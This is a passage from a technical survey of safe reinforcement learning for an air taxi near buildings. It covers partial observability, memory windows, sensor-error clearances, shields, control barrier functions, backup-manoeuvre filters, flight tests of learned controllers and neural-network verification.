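The rover must now take tunnel B whenever the sensor reports rocks. It still enters a rocky tunnel when the sensor wrongly reports none, but this happens in 10 per cent of runs instead of 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues also prove that if at least one policy can meet these constraints, some optimal policy is deterministic, so there is no need to justify a random choice to an aviation authority.

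For the air taxi, the stricter constraint would limit the risk of a crossing after every possible sequence of readings. The policy could no longer continue a landing with a high estimated risk by averaging that risk over many safer landings. But a limit of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at every belief may be impossible to meet, because after one strange reading every available command, including breaking off the approach, might carry a higher risk. The constraint also relies on the belief, so it gives no protection when the belief assigns high probability to the wrong state.

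### How much history a policy needs

A policy cannot store an endless history, so Zaccaria and colleagues let it use only the last l actions and the observations around them. They treat each window as a state of an ordinary CMDP and train the policy on that model. A policy that meets the budget in this simplified model may exceed it in reality, so they work out by how much.

Their main assumption is that old information fades. Take two histories that lead to different beliefs, and add the same action and the same observation to both. The assumption is that the distance between the beliefs shrinks by at least a fraction κ, whatever the action and observation. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any event, so it is at most 1. The argument then goes as follows, for a cost between 0 and 1 at each decision:

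1. Compare the belief from the full history with the belief from the window alone. At the start of the window they differ by at most 1. After l steps of identical actions and observations, they differ by at most (1 − κ)^l.
2. The two beliefs therefore disagree about the expected cost of the present decision by at most 2(1 − κ)^l.
3. They also disagree about which observation comes next, by a total of at most 2(1 − κ)^l. A wrong prediction can change the estimated future cost by at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible discounted cost.
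4. Together, these errors add at most 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ) at each decision.
5. The same error can recur at every later decision. Adding up the discounted errors multiplies the total by another 1/(1 − γ).

The policy's cost in the simplified model therefore differs from its true expected cost by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

If the engineers cut the budget from d to d − δ(l), every policy that meets the reduced budget in the simplified model also meets the original budget in reality. The margin δ(l) is in units of cost and compensates for the information that the simplified model discards.

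With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the formula becomes 20,000 × 0.9^l. The discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the limit is no use to the engineers until the window reaches 51 steps. Limiting the error to 1 takes 94 steps, or 9.4 seconds of flight, and would leave 24 of a budget of 25. Limiting it to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ takes 302 steps, or about 30 seconds. That error would use up nearly the whole catastrophic allowance, but 22 more steps would reduce it to a tenth.

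Like CPO's bound, the formula is undefined for the air taxi's undiscounted cost. But an approach has only H = 1,000 decisions, and the same derivation with a fixed end bounds the error by H(H + 1)(1 − κ)^l. Limiting the error to 1 then takes l = 132 steps, and limiting it to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ takes 339, about a third of the approach.

The method of Zaccaria and colleagues keeps a separate entry for every possible window of past observations and actions. With 10 possible observations and 5 actions, the number of windows grows as 50^l, where l is the window length in steps. At 94 steps there are about 5 × 10¹⁶⁰ windows, far more than any computer could store. A neural network could easily read 339 past observations, and it avoids the table by treating similar histories alike, but the theorem then no longer applies.

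### How fast old information fades

Everything in this calculation depends on κ. If κ were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the windows would have to be about ten times as long. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, show how to derive a rate from a model of the system. They use two overlaps, each between 0 and 1. The overlap δ(T) is the smallest amount that the next-state distributions from any two states have in common. The overlap δ(Q) is the same measure for the sensor readings that any two states produce. At each step, the expected distance between two beliefs is multiplied by at most

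α = (1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(Q))

With δ(T) = 0.5 and δ(Q) = 0.2, α is 0.9, which corresponds to κ = 0.1.

The factor 2 − δ(Q) is never below 1, because a new observation can increase the distance between two beliefs. In one of McDonald and Yüksel's examples, a single reading increases it by 24 per cent on average. The random movement of the system has to offset this increase, and it does so with any sensor when δ(T) is above one half.

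An aircraft moves far too predictably for this condition. An air taxi 12 m from the building and one 40 m away cannot reach the same position within a tenth of a second, so δ(T) is practically 0 and α is at least 1. McDonald and Yüksel work out a case in which the next state has a mean between −t and t, plus normally distributed noise. The condition holds for every sensor once the standard deviation of the noise reaches about 1.5t. If the air taxi stays within 10 m either side of its path, gusts would have to scatter it by about 15 m every tenth of a second.

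The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A perfect sensor makes two beliefs agree after one reading, yet the formula gives it the worst possible factor, 2, so the air taxi's true κ could be much better than the value from the formula. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) points to weaker conditions under which finite windows still work, but these don't give the explicit rate that the engineers need to calculate the cut in the budget.

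They could also estimate κ in simulation by starting two belief trackers from different beliefs, giving them the same readings and measuring how fast their beliefs converge. This would give a typical rate, but the theorem requires a rate that holds for every action and observation. Even McDonald and Yüksel's condition guarantees convergence only on average.

A permanent hidden condition violates the assumption. Suppose a sharp turn early in the approach revealed that an actuator was worn, and the aircraft then flies straight for a minute. Straight flight provides no evidence about the actuator, so the beliefs with and without the early evidence do not get any closer, and κ is 0. A policy with a 30-second window would no longer have data from the turn when it had to brake. For such faults, a separate monitor that records what it has detected is safer than a longer window.

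### What the theorem covers and the gridworld tests

Zaccaria and colleagues train with a version of the Lagrangian method. Their theorem limits how far the expected cost exceeds the budget, but only on average over all rounds of training. Like earlier guarantees for that method, it doesn't cover the final policy.

Besides the error from forgetting, the theorem allows for errors in estimating costs and for unfinished training. The allowance for unfinished training shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of rounds. At γ = 0.99 with five actions, reducing it to 1 would take about 1.3 billion rounds.

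The tests used a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with the start on the left edge, the goal on the right and unsafe cells in between. The agent moves as intended 70 per cent of the time and otherwise in a random direction. It never sees its position, only one of five labels such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and a tenth of the time the label is random. The budget allows 0.692 discounted visits to unsafe cells, with γ at 0.9. These are the averages over 10,000 rounds of training:

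| Window (l) | Possible windows of full length | Reward | Cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3.18 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 3.33 | 0.24 |

More memory improved both reward and safety, as the theory predicts. But even with the longest window, the average cost was 34 per cent over the budget. Zaccaria and colleagues did not cut the budget in these runs because they did not assume κ was known. With a window of 4, the prescribed cut would have left a positive budget only if κ were above about 0.76. In separate runs with a window of 3, they tried three tighter budgets not derived from κ, which lowered the cost but also reduced the reward somewhat.

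They also measured how much partial observation reduces reward when planning is nearly perfect. A planner that knew the true position achieved a reward of 4.16 within the budget. One that tracked an exact belief over all 49 cells achieved 3.43, or 18 per cent less. Near unsafe cells, the second planner tended to head for the edge of the grid instead of the central corridor.

### Clearance for sensor error

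Sensor uncertainty also increases the clearance an aircraft needs. Suppose the range sensor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, twice the earlier figure, and the policy relies on one reading. The catastrophic allowance requires 6.2 standard deviations, or 6.2 m of extra clearance. With the earlier 1.6 m for delay and gusts also included, the air taxi would have to plan to pass at 17.8 m.

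Averaging helps if the errors are independent. The average of ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.32 m, which reduces the required clearance to about 2 m. But those readings are 0.45 seconds old on average, and an aircraft drifting at 2 m/s covers 0.9 m in that time, so the actual reduction is smaller. Averaging also does not remove error that stays constant throughout the approach, so the constant error in the earlier example would still require 3.1 m of clearance.

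The shape of the distribution matters far more than averaging. All the distributions below have a standard deviation of 1 m, apart from a negligible increase in the second:

| Distribution of the range error | Clearance for 1 in 1,000 | Clearance for 1 in three billion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.1 m | 6.2 m |
| Normal, but with a standard deviation of 10 m on one approach in a million | 3.1 m | 34 m |
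| Laplace, whose tails fall exponentially | 4.4 m | 15 m |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 4.6 m | 95 m |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 5.9 m | 860 m |

At one in 1,000, a level engineers can test, the clearances differ by less than 3 m, but at the catastrophic allowance they range from 6 m to nearly a kilometre. Engineers could not distinguish the first two rows with ten thousand test readings, because the difference appears on one approach in a million.

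An air taxi could not land in a city while staying 95 m from every building, so engineers would need either a physical reason why large errors cannot occur or a second sensor that works on a different principle. With two sensors, the aircraft would use the shorter of the two measured distances. If each sensor overestimated the distance by more than 6 m on one approach in 55,000, and the errors were independent, both would do so on one approach in three billion. Each sensor would then need only tens or hundreds of thousands of test approaches, but the engineers would have to show that the large errors are independent.

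### Policies with a memory

Most engineers would use a recurrent policy instead of a table of histories. A recurrent network keeps internal numbers, updates them with each observation and action, and bases its next command on them. Shankar and colleagues used one for their quadcopter. The memory has no fixed window and can in principle retain an early sign of a worn actuator. But the network learns to retain only what affected reward or cost in the simulator, so it may not learn to recognise a fault that the simulator rarely produces.

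*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a controller with a simpler memory, which keeps a compact summary of recent history instead of calculating a belief. The controller estimates how dangerous each possible action would be in the near future. The paper reports a good balance of performance, safety and computing time in blood glucose control and simulated navigation. The approach assumes that recent history is enough to recognise the danger, so it is unsuitable for faults whose only signs appeared long ago.

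### Training with access to the true state

Engineers can train a policy using the simulator's true state, which is privileged information that the aircraft will not have. The simplest way is to train a teacher that receives the true state, then train a student to imitate it from sensor readings. But the teacher's behaviour can be unsafe for the student. A teacher with its exact distance may safely pass the building at 10.1 m, while a student that aims for the same distance with a sensor error of 1 m would come inside 10 m on nearly half its approaches. The student needs a more cautious path, which the teacher never demonstrates.

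*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the true state mainly to the parts that the robot does not need after training. Two networks learn to predict how the world develops, one from camera images and one from the true state. The policy chooses actions from the image-based memory alone, while the networks that estimate its future reward and cost also use the true state. Training also pushes the image-based memory to resemble one that includes the true state. An augmented Lagrangian sets the penalty on cost.

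The robots navigated using 64-by-64-pixel camera images. On three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the finished policies had average costs of 0.43, 0.73 and 0.83 over episodes of 1,000 decisions. The 0.73 was for PointGoal2, so the worst tenth of episodes there averaged at most 7.3. Tetteh and Fleming measured tail costs of 350 and more on the same task with standard algorithms. This weakens the case that navigation tasks make tail costs uncontrollable, although the set-ups differed and each evaluation had only ten episodes.

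Training took 28 per cent longer than for the same kind of method without privileged information. The teacher-and-student version did much worse. Giving the true state only to the judging networks helped little, so most of the benefit came from the better memory. Huang and colleagues also found tasks on which privileged information did not help.

They argue that a cost estimate based only on the belief tends to be too low, but their proof compares the highest values any policy could reach with and without access to the true state. For one fixed policy, the expected cost given the belief is the average of its expected costs in the possible states and histories, so accurate estimates of the two are equal. Privileged training can make the estimate easier to learn but provides no guarantee. A cost of 0.43 per episode is close to the air taxi's training budget of 1 and about a billion times the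 catastrophic allowance.

### Shields that track every possible state

A shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation. Under partial observation, it can track the set of all states consistent with the observations so far, without assigning them probabilities. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) update this set after each action by collecting every state the system could have moved to and removing those that could not have produced the new observation.

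Suppose the range sensor is never wrong by more than 3 m and the air taxi moves at most 0.2 m between decisions. A reading of 15 m puts the true distance between 12 and 18 m. One decision later, it is between 11.8 and 18.2 m. If the next reading is 13 m, which allows 10 to 16 m, the true distance must be between 11.8 and 16 m. The shield permits a command only if some safe course of action remains from every distance in that range. A policy under the shield is safe in the true state, not just on average over the belief, both during and after training.

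The guarantee requires a correct list of possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities. Engineers may include transitions that never happen, which makes the shield more cautious, but must not leave out any that do. If sensor errors are modeled as normally distributed, every distance can produce every reading, so the set of possible distances never shrinks. The engineers would have to cap the error at some value, and a reflection that caused a larger error could then remove the true distance from the set. If the set became empty, the engineers would know that the model is wrong, but readings that are all wrong by the same amount can keep that from ever happening.

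The number of possible sets also grows exponentially with the number of cells. An 8-by-8 grid has 64 cells and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ non-empty sets of cells. Carr and colleagues divide the problem into parts, compute a small shield for each and add the bordering cells so that the system can pass safely from one part to the next. Four quadrants of 16 cells have only about 262,000 sets in total, before adding the borders. The method handled environments a hundred times larger than comparable methods could, and shielded agents needed fewer training episodes than unshielded ones. These environments were still small and discrete. Applying the method to an aircraft would first require dividing its position, speed, tilt and faults into cells without leaving out any possible movement.

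### Barrier conditions widened for measurement error

A control barrier function avoids dividing the state into cells. It is a number h that is positive in safe states, and a filter changes the policy's command as little as possible so that h can't fall too fast as it nears zero. In a simplified case where the air taxi commands its speed directly, h could be the distance minus 10 m, and the filter could require

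closing speed ≤ 0.5 × (distance − 10 m)

with the speed in metres per second. At 14 m from the building, the aircraft may approach at 2 m/s, and at 10 m it must stop. But if the sensor reads 14 m when the true distance is 11 m, the filter allows 2 m/s where the safe limit is 0.5 m/s. Widening the condition for an error of up to 3 m means calculating with the reading minus 3 m, so that the aircraft stops when the sensor reads 13 m.

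Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, developed widened conditions of this kind and tried them on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. Their theory guarantees safety despite imperfect measurements, but only if the error has a known limit, as *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) explains. The 2025 paper proposes another form, the robust control barrier function.

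Steering around an obstacle is harder than stopping in front of a wall. If the aircraft may be slightly left or slightly right of an obstacle's centre, going left is best in one case and going right in the other. A filter that must find one command suited to every possible position may not settle on either direction. Rober and colleagues therefore use the worst possible state only for the part of the barrier condition that does not depend on the command, and the estimated state for the command's effect. The chosen command is then not guaranteed to satisfy the condition in every possible state, but the filter can check the remaining margin afterwards. If the margin is large enough, the condition holds in all of them.

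They also trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation. It is faster and less cautious, but has no formal guarantee. The table gives their results for a simulated quadcopter that had to fly past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m, in 1,000 runs per method at an error setting of 0.3:

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
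| Robust barrier, weaker setting | 15.5% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Robust barrier, stronger setting | 3.8% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Robust barrier, self-adjusting | 15.7% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| One command for every possible state | 0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case without the command's effect | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned correction | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The filter that looked for one command for every possible state also failed to reach the goal in time in 2 per cent of runs. The robust barriers had no unsafe runs at an error setting of 0.1, but a filter that passes its tests at one level of sensor error may fail at another.

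Rober and colleagues tested a four-legged robot whose belief about its position was confidently wrong. They shifted its position estimate sideways by 15 cm, in addition to its natural drift. With the ordinary barrier filter, the robot collided with an obstacle in three of ten trials, while with the learned correction it completed all ten without a collision. If the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would fall on the ordinary one about one time in ten, so these counts alone are weak evidence. The recorded paths are more convincing, because they show the ordinary filter steering correctly around the obstacles' estimated positions, which were wrong.

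The learned correction worked because Rober and colleagues had measured the drift beforehand and given the filter an error limit that grew as the robot walked. The air taxi's filter would need a limit that holds on all but one approach in three billion, but the filter cannot determine how heavy the tail of the sensor error is.

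## Safety filters that override the learned policy

Because a safety filter can override any command from the policy, engineers can base their safety proof on the filter without assuming that the policy's commands are correct.

A filter is far easier to examine than a network. A rule such as "brake when the remaining distance is no longer than the stopping distance" takes a few lines of code, and each line traces back to the 10 m requirement, so ordinary development assurance works on it. Engineers can also retrain the network without invalidating the safety argument, provided the filter and its assumptions stay the same. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trip system on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, lets engineers update AI agents after a flight and fly them again within hours without airworthiness problems.

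Safety filters are older than learned controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) gives the example of the ground collision avoidance system on military jets. When the system predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, whatever the pilot is doing.

### A shield computed from a finite model

If the system has finitely many states and engineers know the probability of every transition, a computer can work out the risk of each state in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from state s:

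β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe; otherwise β(s) = the smallest value, over all actions, of the average of β over the next states

The usual solution method starts with β = 0 in every safe state and applies the rule repeatedly. Stopping early leaves β too low, which is an error in the unsafe direction, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use algorithms that give an upper bound instead.

Their shield then adds a safety level to the state, which is the risk the policy may still take. It starts at the permitted probability p. With each action, the policy also chooses a safety level for every state that might follow. The average of the new levels, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the bound on β for its state. Suppose the air taxi's level is one in a million and its next action leads to calm air or a gust with equal probability. If the policy can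 avoid any later crossing in calm air, it can set the level there to zero and the level in the gust to two in a million.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that acts on the state and its safety level keeps the total probability of failure within p, during training and afterwards. The best such policy also earns nearly as much reward as the best of all policies that meet the limit. But the air taxi's engineers would need transition probabilities accurate enough to support p = 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and no wind record could provide them. The shields of Carr and colleagues need only a list of possible transitions, but they treat a one-in-a-billion gust the same as any other.

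### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function works with continuous motion. Suppose the state x changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the command, f(x) is the motion that happens whatever the command, and g(x) is the command's effect. The function h(x) is a barrier function if, in every state where it is zero or positive, some achievable command satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

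The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α, which is zero at zero and increases with h, sets how fast h may fall.

In the earlier example, the air taxi commanded its speed directly, and h was the distance minus 10 m. An aircraft that commands acceleration needs room to stop, so h must include its speed:

h = distance − 10 m − v² / 2a

Here v is the closing speed and a is the strongest possible braking. With v = 2 m/s, a = 1 m/s² and α(h) = 0.5h, the filter requires no braking at 16 m from the building, at least 0.5 m/s² at 14 m, and the full 1 m/s² at 12 m. At 11 m it would require 1.25 m/s², which the motors can't deliver, so the guarantee holds only if the aircraft never gets into that state.

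The hard part is finding a valid h, which must account for every way in which limited actuators could leave the aircraft without a safe command. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues write in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that numerical methods for computing the largest possible safe set do not scale beyond about six continuous state variables. A multirotor's position, velocity and tilt already require more than six.

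### Predictive filters and backup manoeuvres

A predictive filter avoids computing the whole safe set by planning an escape from the present state at every decision. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, set out the method:

1. The filter searches a model for a plan of N commands whose first command is as close as possible to the policy's.
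2. Every state in the plan must respect the limits, and the last must lie in a terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the air taxi, this could be a hover well away from the building.
3. The filter applies the first command and plans again at the next decision.
4. If it finds no new plan, it carries on with the previous one, which still ends in the terminal set.

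An aircraft that starts with an escape plan therefore always has one, if the model is right. To allow for disturbances, the filter surrounds the planned path with a tube of possible states and requires the whole tube to stay within the limits. Gronauer and colleagues learned their model from data, using several neural networks, each with its own tube. Their method had far fewer violations than comparable learning methods, and none when they added a coarse engineering model. The method assumes that the tubes contain the real motion, which they call a very strong assumption because a network is accurate only where it has data.

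Using one fixed backup manoeuvre is simpler still. The filter of Singletary and colleagues, called Guardrails, simulates the backup for T seconds from the present state. It takes the smallest safety value along the way, or the value at the end if that is lower, and calls the result h_I. It then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = exp(−β × max(0, h_I))

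In this formula, β is a constant that engineers choose. With β = 1, the backup has a weight of 14 per cent at h_I = 2 and full control at h_I = 0, so the pilot, human or learned, loses authority gradually. An abrupt switch gives the same protection but can make the aircraft jerk back and forth near the limit.

| Filter | Where the margin sits | What engineers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from a finite model | In the permitted probability p and the upward rounding of each state's risk | A complete set of states with correct transition probabilities |
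| Control barrier function | In the shape of h and in how slowly α lets it fall | Correct equations of motion, and enough braking in every accepted state |
| Predictive filter | In the width of the tube and the choice of terminal set | Disturbances and model errors that stay inside the tube |
| Backup manoeuvre | In the clearance left along the simulated backup | A backup that works in the air as it does in the simulation, and a safe state at its end |

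All four also need an accurate estimate of the current state, or an allowance for the error in it.

### Where the air taxi's filter must act

Suppose the air taxi approaches the building at 2 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s². The filter checks every 0.1 seconds, and the aircraft takes 0.3 seconds to respond. If the filter lets one command through, braking can't begin for another 0.4 seconds.

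| What the filter allows for | Distance needed to stop | Filter must act at |
|---|---|---|
| Braking alone | 2.0 m | 12.0 m |
| Also 0.4 s before braking begins | 2.8 m | 12.8 m |
| Also a policy that accelerates towards the building during that time | 3.8 m | 13.8 m |
| Also a gust of 1 m/s² for one second | 6.6 m | 16.6 m |
| Also a sensor error of 3.1 m | 9.7 m | a reading of 19.7 m |

The gust costs more than the 1 m allowance in the earlier sum of distances because it cancels the brakes for as long as it lasts, while the aircraft keeps moving towards the building. (The calculation starts the gust at the moment of the check, which is the worst time.)

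The required distance depends strongly on closing speed. If the air taxi flies parallel to the wall, the same calculation gives 14.1 m, including the sensor error. An aircraft that holds the earlier planned distance of 14.7 m would pass without intervention.

The filter's protection also depends on the condition of the actuators. If wear halves both braking and acceleration, the aircraft needs 11 m to stop instead of 6.6 m. A filter that assumes healthy actuators would brake too late, and the aircraft would stop 5.6 m from the building, closer than the 10 m limit allows.

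### The cost in performance

Oh and colleagues proved in 2026 that filtering doesn't inherently cancel the benefit of a learned policy, though a filter that acts at nearly 20 m may seem to. They consider a perfect filter, which stops every unsafe command and leaves safe ones unchanged. A command is safe if the system can stay safe forever from every state that can follow it.

Training with this filter in place never causes a violation. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems also converges here, and the policy it finds, when run with the same filter, earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. This is because the filter leaves every safe command available and replaces each unsafe command with a safe one.

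The theorem assumes that the dynamics do not change over time, every run starts in a safe state, and a perfect filter exists. With normally distributed gusts, no state near a building would count as safe, so engineers would again have to assume a maximum gust strength. The result also applies only to the end of training and does not establish how fast the policy learns.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. One filter simulated each proposed command followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the command if the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the final rewards matched or exceeded those of CPO and of training without a filter. The other filter used a network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with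 the unfiltered methods. The first filter used an accurate simulation of the car, which engineers don't have for an aircraft in gusty air.

For a filter that intervenes too readily, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give a limit on the loss. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

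2P / (1 − γ) + ε

Here P is the probability that the filter would override the best policy, and ε is the shortfall from imperfect training. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so if P is 1 per cent, the filter reduces the return by at most 2 per cent of this maximum.

During training, engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the policy proposes a command and receives the reward for the command the filter applied. They can also make the filter the last layer of the policy and let the training signal pass through it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proved that the best achievable return is the same either way. For some algorithms with random policies, even the individual updates are identical.

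With deterministic policies, placing the filter inside the policy can lead to different results than placing it in the environment. Suppose the filter reduces commanded closing speeds of 5 m/s and 3 m/s to 2 m/s. Both commands then earn the same reward, which doesn't reflect that 3 m/s was closer to a safe command. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It does more harm when the filter is inside the policy, because the training signal vanishes in the blocked direction. When the filter is in the environment, errors in the learned value estimate can leave a useful slope. Penalizing the difference between the proposed and applied commands helps in both cases. With suitable remedies, filtering inside the policy matched or outperformed filtering in the environment.

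### Provable safety in ten dimensions

The size of the safe region depends on how good the backup is. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trains the backup with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a small base set quickly and safely. Engineers only have to prove that a simple linear controller can hold the system inside the base set. They don't have to certify the learned backup, because the filter simulates it at every decision and relies on it only where the simulation ends safely.

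The main test used a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state, which had to track a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 m while staying below a 3 m ceiling. With the safety filter, the quadrotor never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 flights from ten training runs. A Lagrangian method stayed safe in 59 per cent of flights and CPO in 70 per cent. The learned backup could recover from 84 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for a hand-designed one, and cut the average tracking error from 1.34 to 0.59 m. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, or 0.82 milliseconds when two walls were added to the ceiling.

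The guarantee requires a known model with no random disturbance. The 10,000 flights were simulated in such a model, so they confirm the mathematics and the code but do not show how a real drone would behave in wind.

### Reliance on the filter, conflicting limits and shared sensors

A policy trained with a safety filter may never learn to act safely without it. Removing the filter layer from the trained quadrotor policy reduced the share of safe flights from 100 per cent to zero.

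This weakens the earlier calculation that divided the catastrophic allowance between the policy and an independent filter. If the policy steers toward the building on every approach, the filter has to meet the whole allowance alone. A single failure of the filter would also cause a catastrophe, which the FAA's rule on single failures forbids.

One reply is to train the policy so that it no longer needs the filter. Wagener and colleagues let a backup controller take over whenever the policy proposes an action that is too risky compared with the backup's. Each takeover ends the episode for the learner, with a penalty of 1. They prove that, without the filter, the trained policy's probability of failure exceeds the backup's by at most ε, where ε is again the training shortfall. This protection is useful, but no one could show that ε is anywhere near 10⁻¹⁰ for a neural network.

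Filters that each enforce a separate limit can conflict. If a crane stands on the other side of the approach path and each obstacle has its own filter, the one for the building may steer the air taxi towards the crane. Singletary and colleagues combine all limits into one safety function by taking the smallest of their values, and then use a backup that satisfies all of them together. For the F-16, this backup is a level 180-degree turn, which moves the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude.

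Combining limits shrinks the safe region and sometimes eliminates it. With the figures above, an air taxi flying exactly midway between the building and the crane can pass without intervention only if the two are at least 28 m apart. Hovering, the obvious backup for a multirotor, also conflicts with a limited battery. Engineers have to find such conflicts before flight, because a filter with no acceptable command left can only output the least bad one.

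The hardest objection to answer is that the policy and the filter share sensors. A false range reading, such as one caused by a reflection from a glass wall, makes the policy fly too close and the filter brake too late. A separate sensor and computer for the filter would help, but they add weight and cost, and the applicant must still show that fog or rain would not mislead both sensors at once.

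### Learned controllers in flight

Learned policies have flown the X-62A aircraft in real air combat manoeuvres. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reported several flights of AI agents against simulated opponents. The engineers had no major problems but found differences from the simulation. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company trained its agents for the aircraft with reinforcement learning. Edwards Air Force Base reported that in later dogfights the safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently but never had to.

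Human pilots and a restricted flight envelope bounded these policies. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a formation flight test with both protections. The test system confines the experiment to a smaller envelope than the aircraft's own, engineers try every scenario in simulation first, and the pilots take over if conditions go beyond those foreseen. The agents themselves needed no certificate, but this safety argument would not apply to an air taxi without a pilot.

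Guardrails flew on the same aircraft in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of a learned policy. In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the force felt on board as a multiple of gravity). The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and the commanded load factor between 0.2 and 4, but the measured load factor overshot by fractions of 1 g. The filter's model treats the aircraft as a point mass in still air and predicts no overshoot, so even a successful filter needs a margin for what its model omits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a barrier filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

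On 30 October 2025, a network trained in simulation turned InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, to a new orientation. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* that the satellite came within one degree of the target on every axis after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the test. The satellite turns by spinning its reaction wheels the other way, and the software clipped both the commanded torque and the wheel speed to fixed limits. A separate monitor, the Safety Cage, would have shut the controller down if the satellite had rotated faster than 20 degrees a second.

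Switching off is a good backup for a satellite, which can drift harmlessly for a while, but not for an aircraft beside a building. The test also measured orientation only relative to the starting orientation, by adding up gyroscope readings, so it was evidence about control but not about the satellite's true orientation. A gyroscope that read too low could have given both the policy and the monitor wrong data.

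Djebko and colleagues call this the first AI-based attitude controller to succeed in orbit. But five months earlier, a neural network had replaced the standard attitude control of Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*). The robot undocked, manoeuvred and docked again in about five minutes, according to The Debrief's *US Navy Scientists Teach Zero Gravity Robot to Fly in Space*. The short duration and the location inside the station limited the risk. The test shows that a policy trained in simulation can work in weightlessness, but one short run provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

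### What a CMDP adds to a filter

A cost budget for the 10 m limit may seem redundant once a filter enforces that limit. Oh and colleagues train without any cost term and describe their problem as an extreme case of the CMDP in which the budget is exactly zero. Their method is simpler when the limit is hard and the model is good.

A budget can limit how often the policy needs the filter. Suppose the cost is 1 for any approach on which the filter intervenes and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.01. A training batch of 197 approaches then contains about two interventions, which is enough to learn from, whereas under a budget of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ it would almost never contain one. Engineers can also measure the intervention rate with the filter switched on. Filtered and unfiltered approaches are identical until the first intervention, so if the filter catches every danger, a policy that meets the 0.01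 budget would cross the line on at most 1 per cent of approaches without the filter.

The filter could then fail on one in 30 million of the approaches that need it, instead of one in three billion, and the filter and policy together would still meet the catastrophic allowance. This hundredfold relaxation holds only if the filter is at least as reliable in the situations that the policy handles badly, such as when a sensor they share gives a false reading.

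Budgets also suit quantities that matter on average, such as noise over a neighbourhood, battery use or passenger comfort. A filter would be unsuitable here because no single second of noise is catastrophic. An authority or operator can state the acceptable average directly as d.

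## Proving that a trained policy is safe

Engineers can prove safety using the filter alone, or try to prove that the trained network stays within its limits without a filter.

### What the proof states

Engineers first have to fix what the proof is about. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use these ingredients:

- an operating domain, meaning the region of states for which engineers want to certify the system
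- a set of initial states inside that region
- a set of disturbances that may push the system at each step
- a set of unsafe states to avoid
- a number of time steps.

The system is safe if no combination of an initial state and a sequence of allowed disturbances leads to an unsafe state within a given number of steps. Akinwande and colleagues also require every run to reach a set of goal states, so a policy that keeps an air taxi hovering forever would fail.

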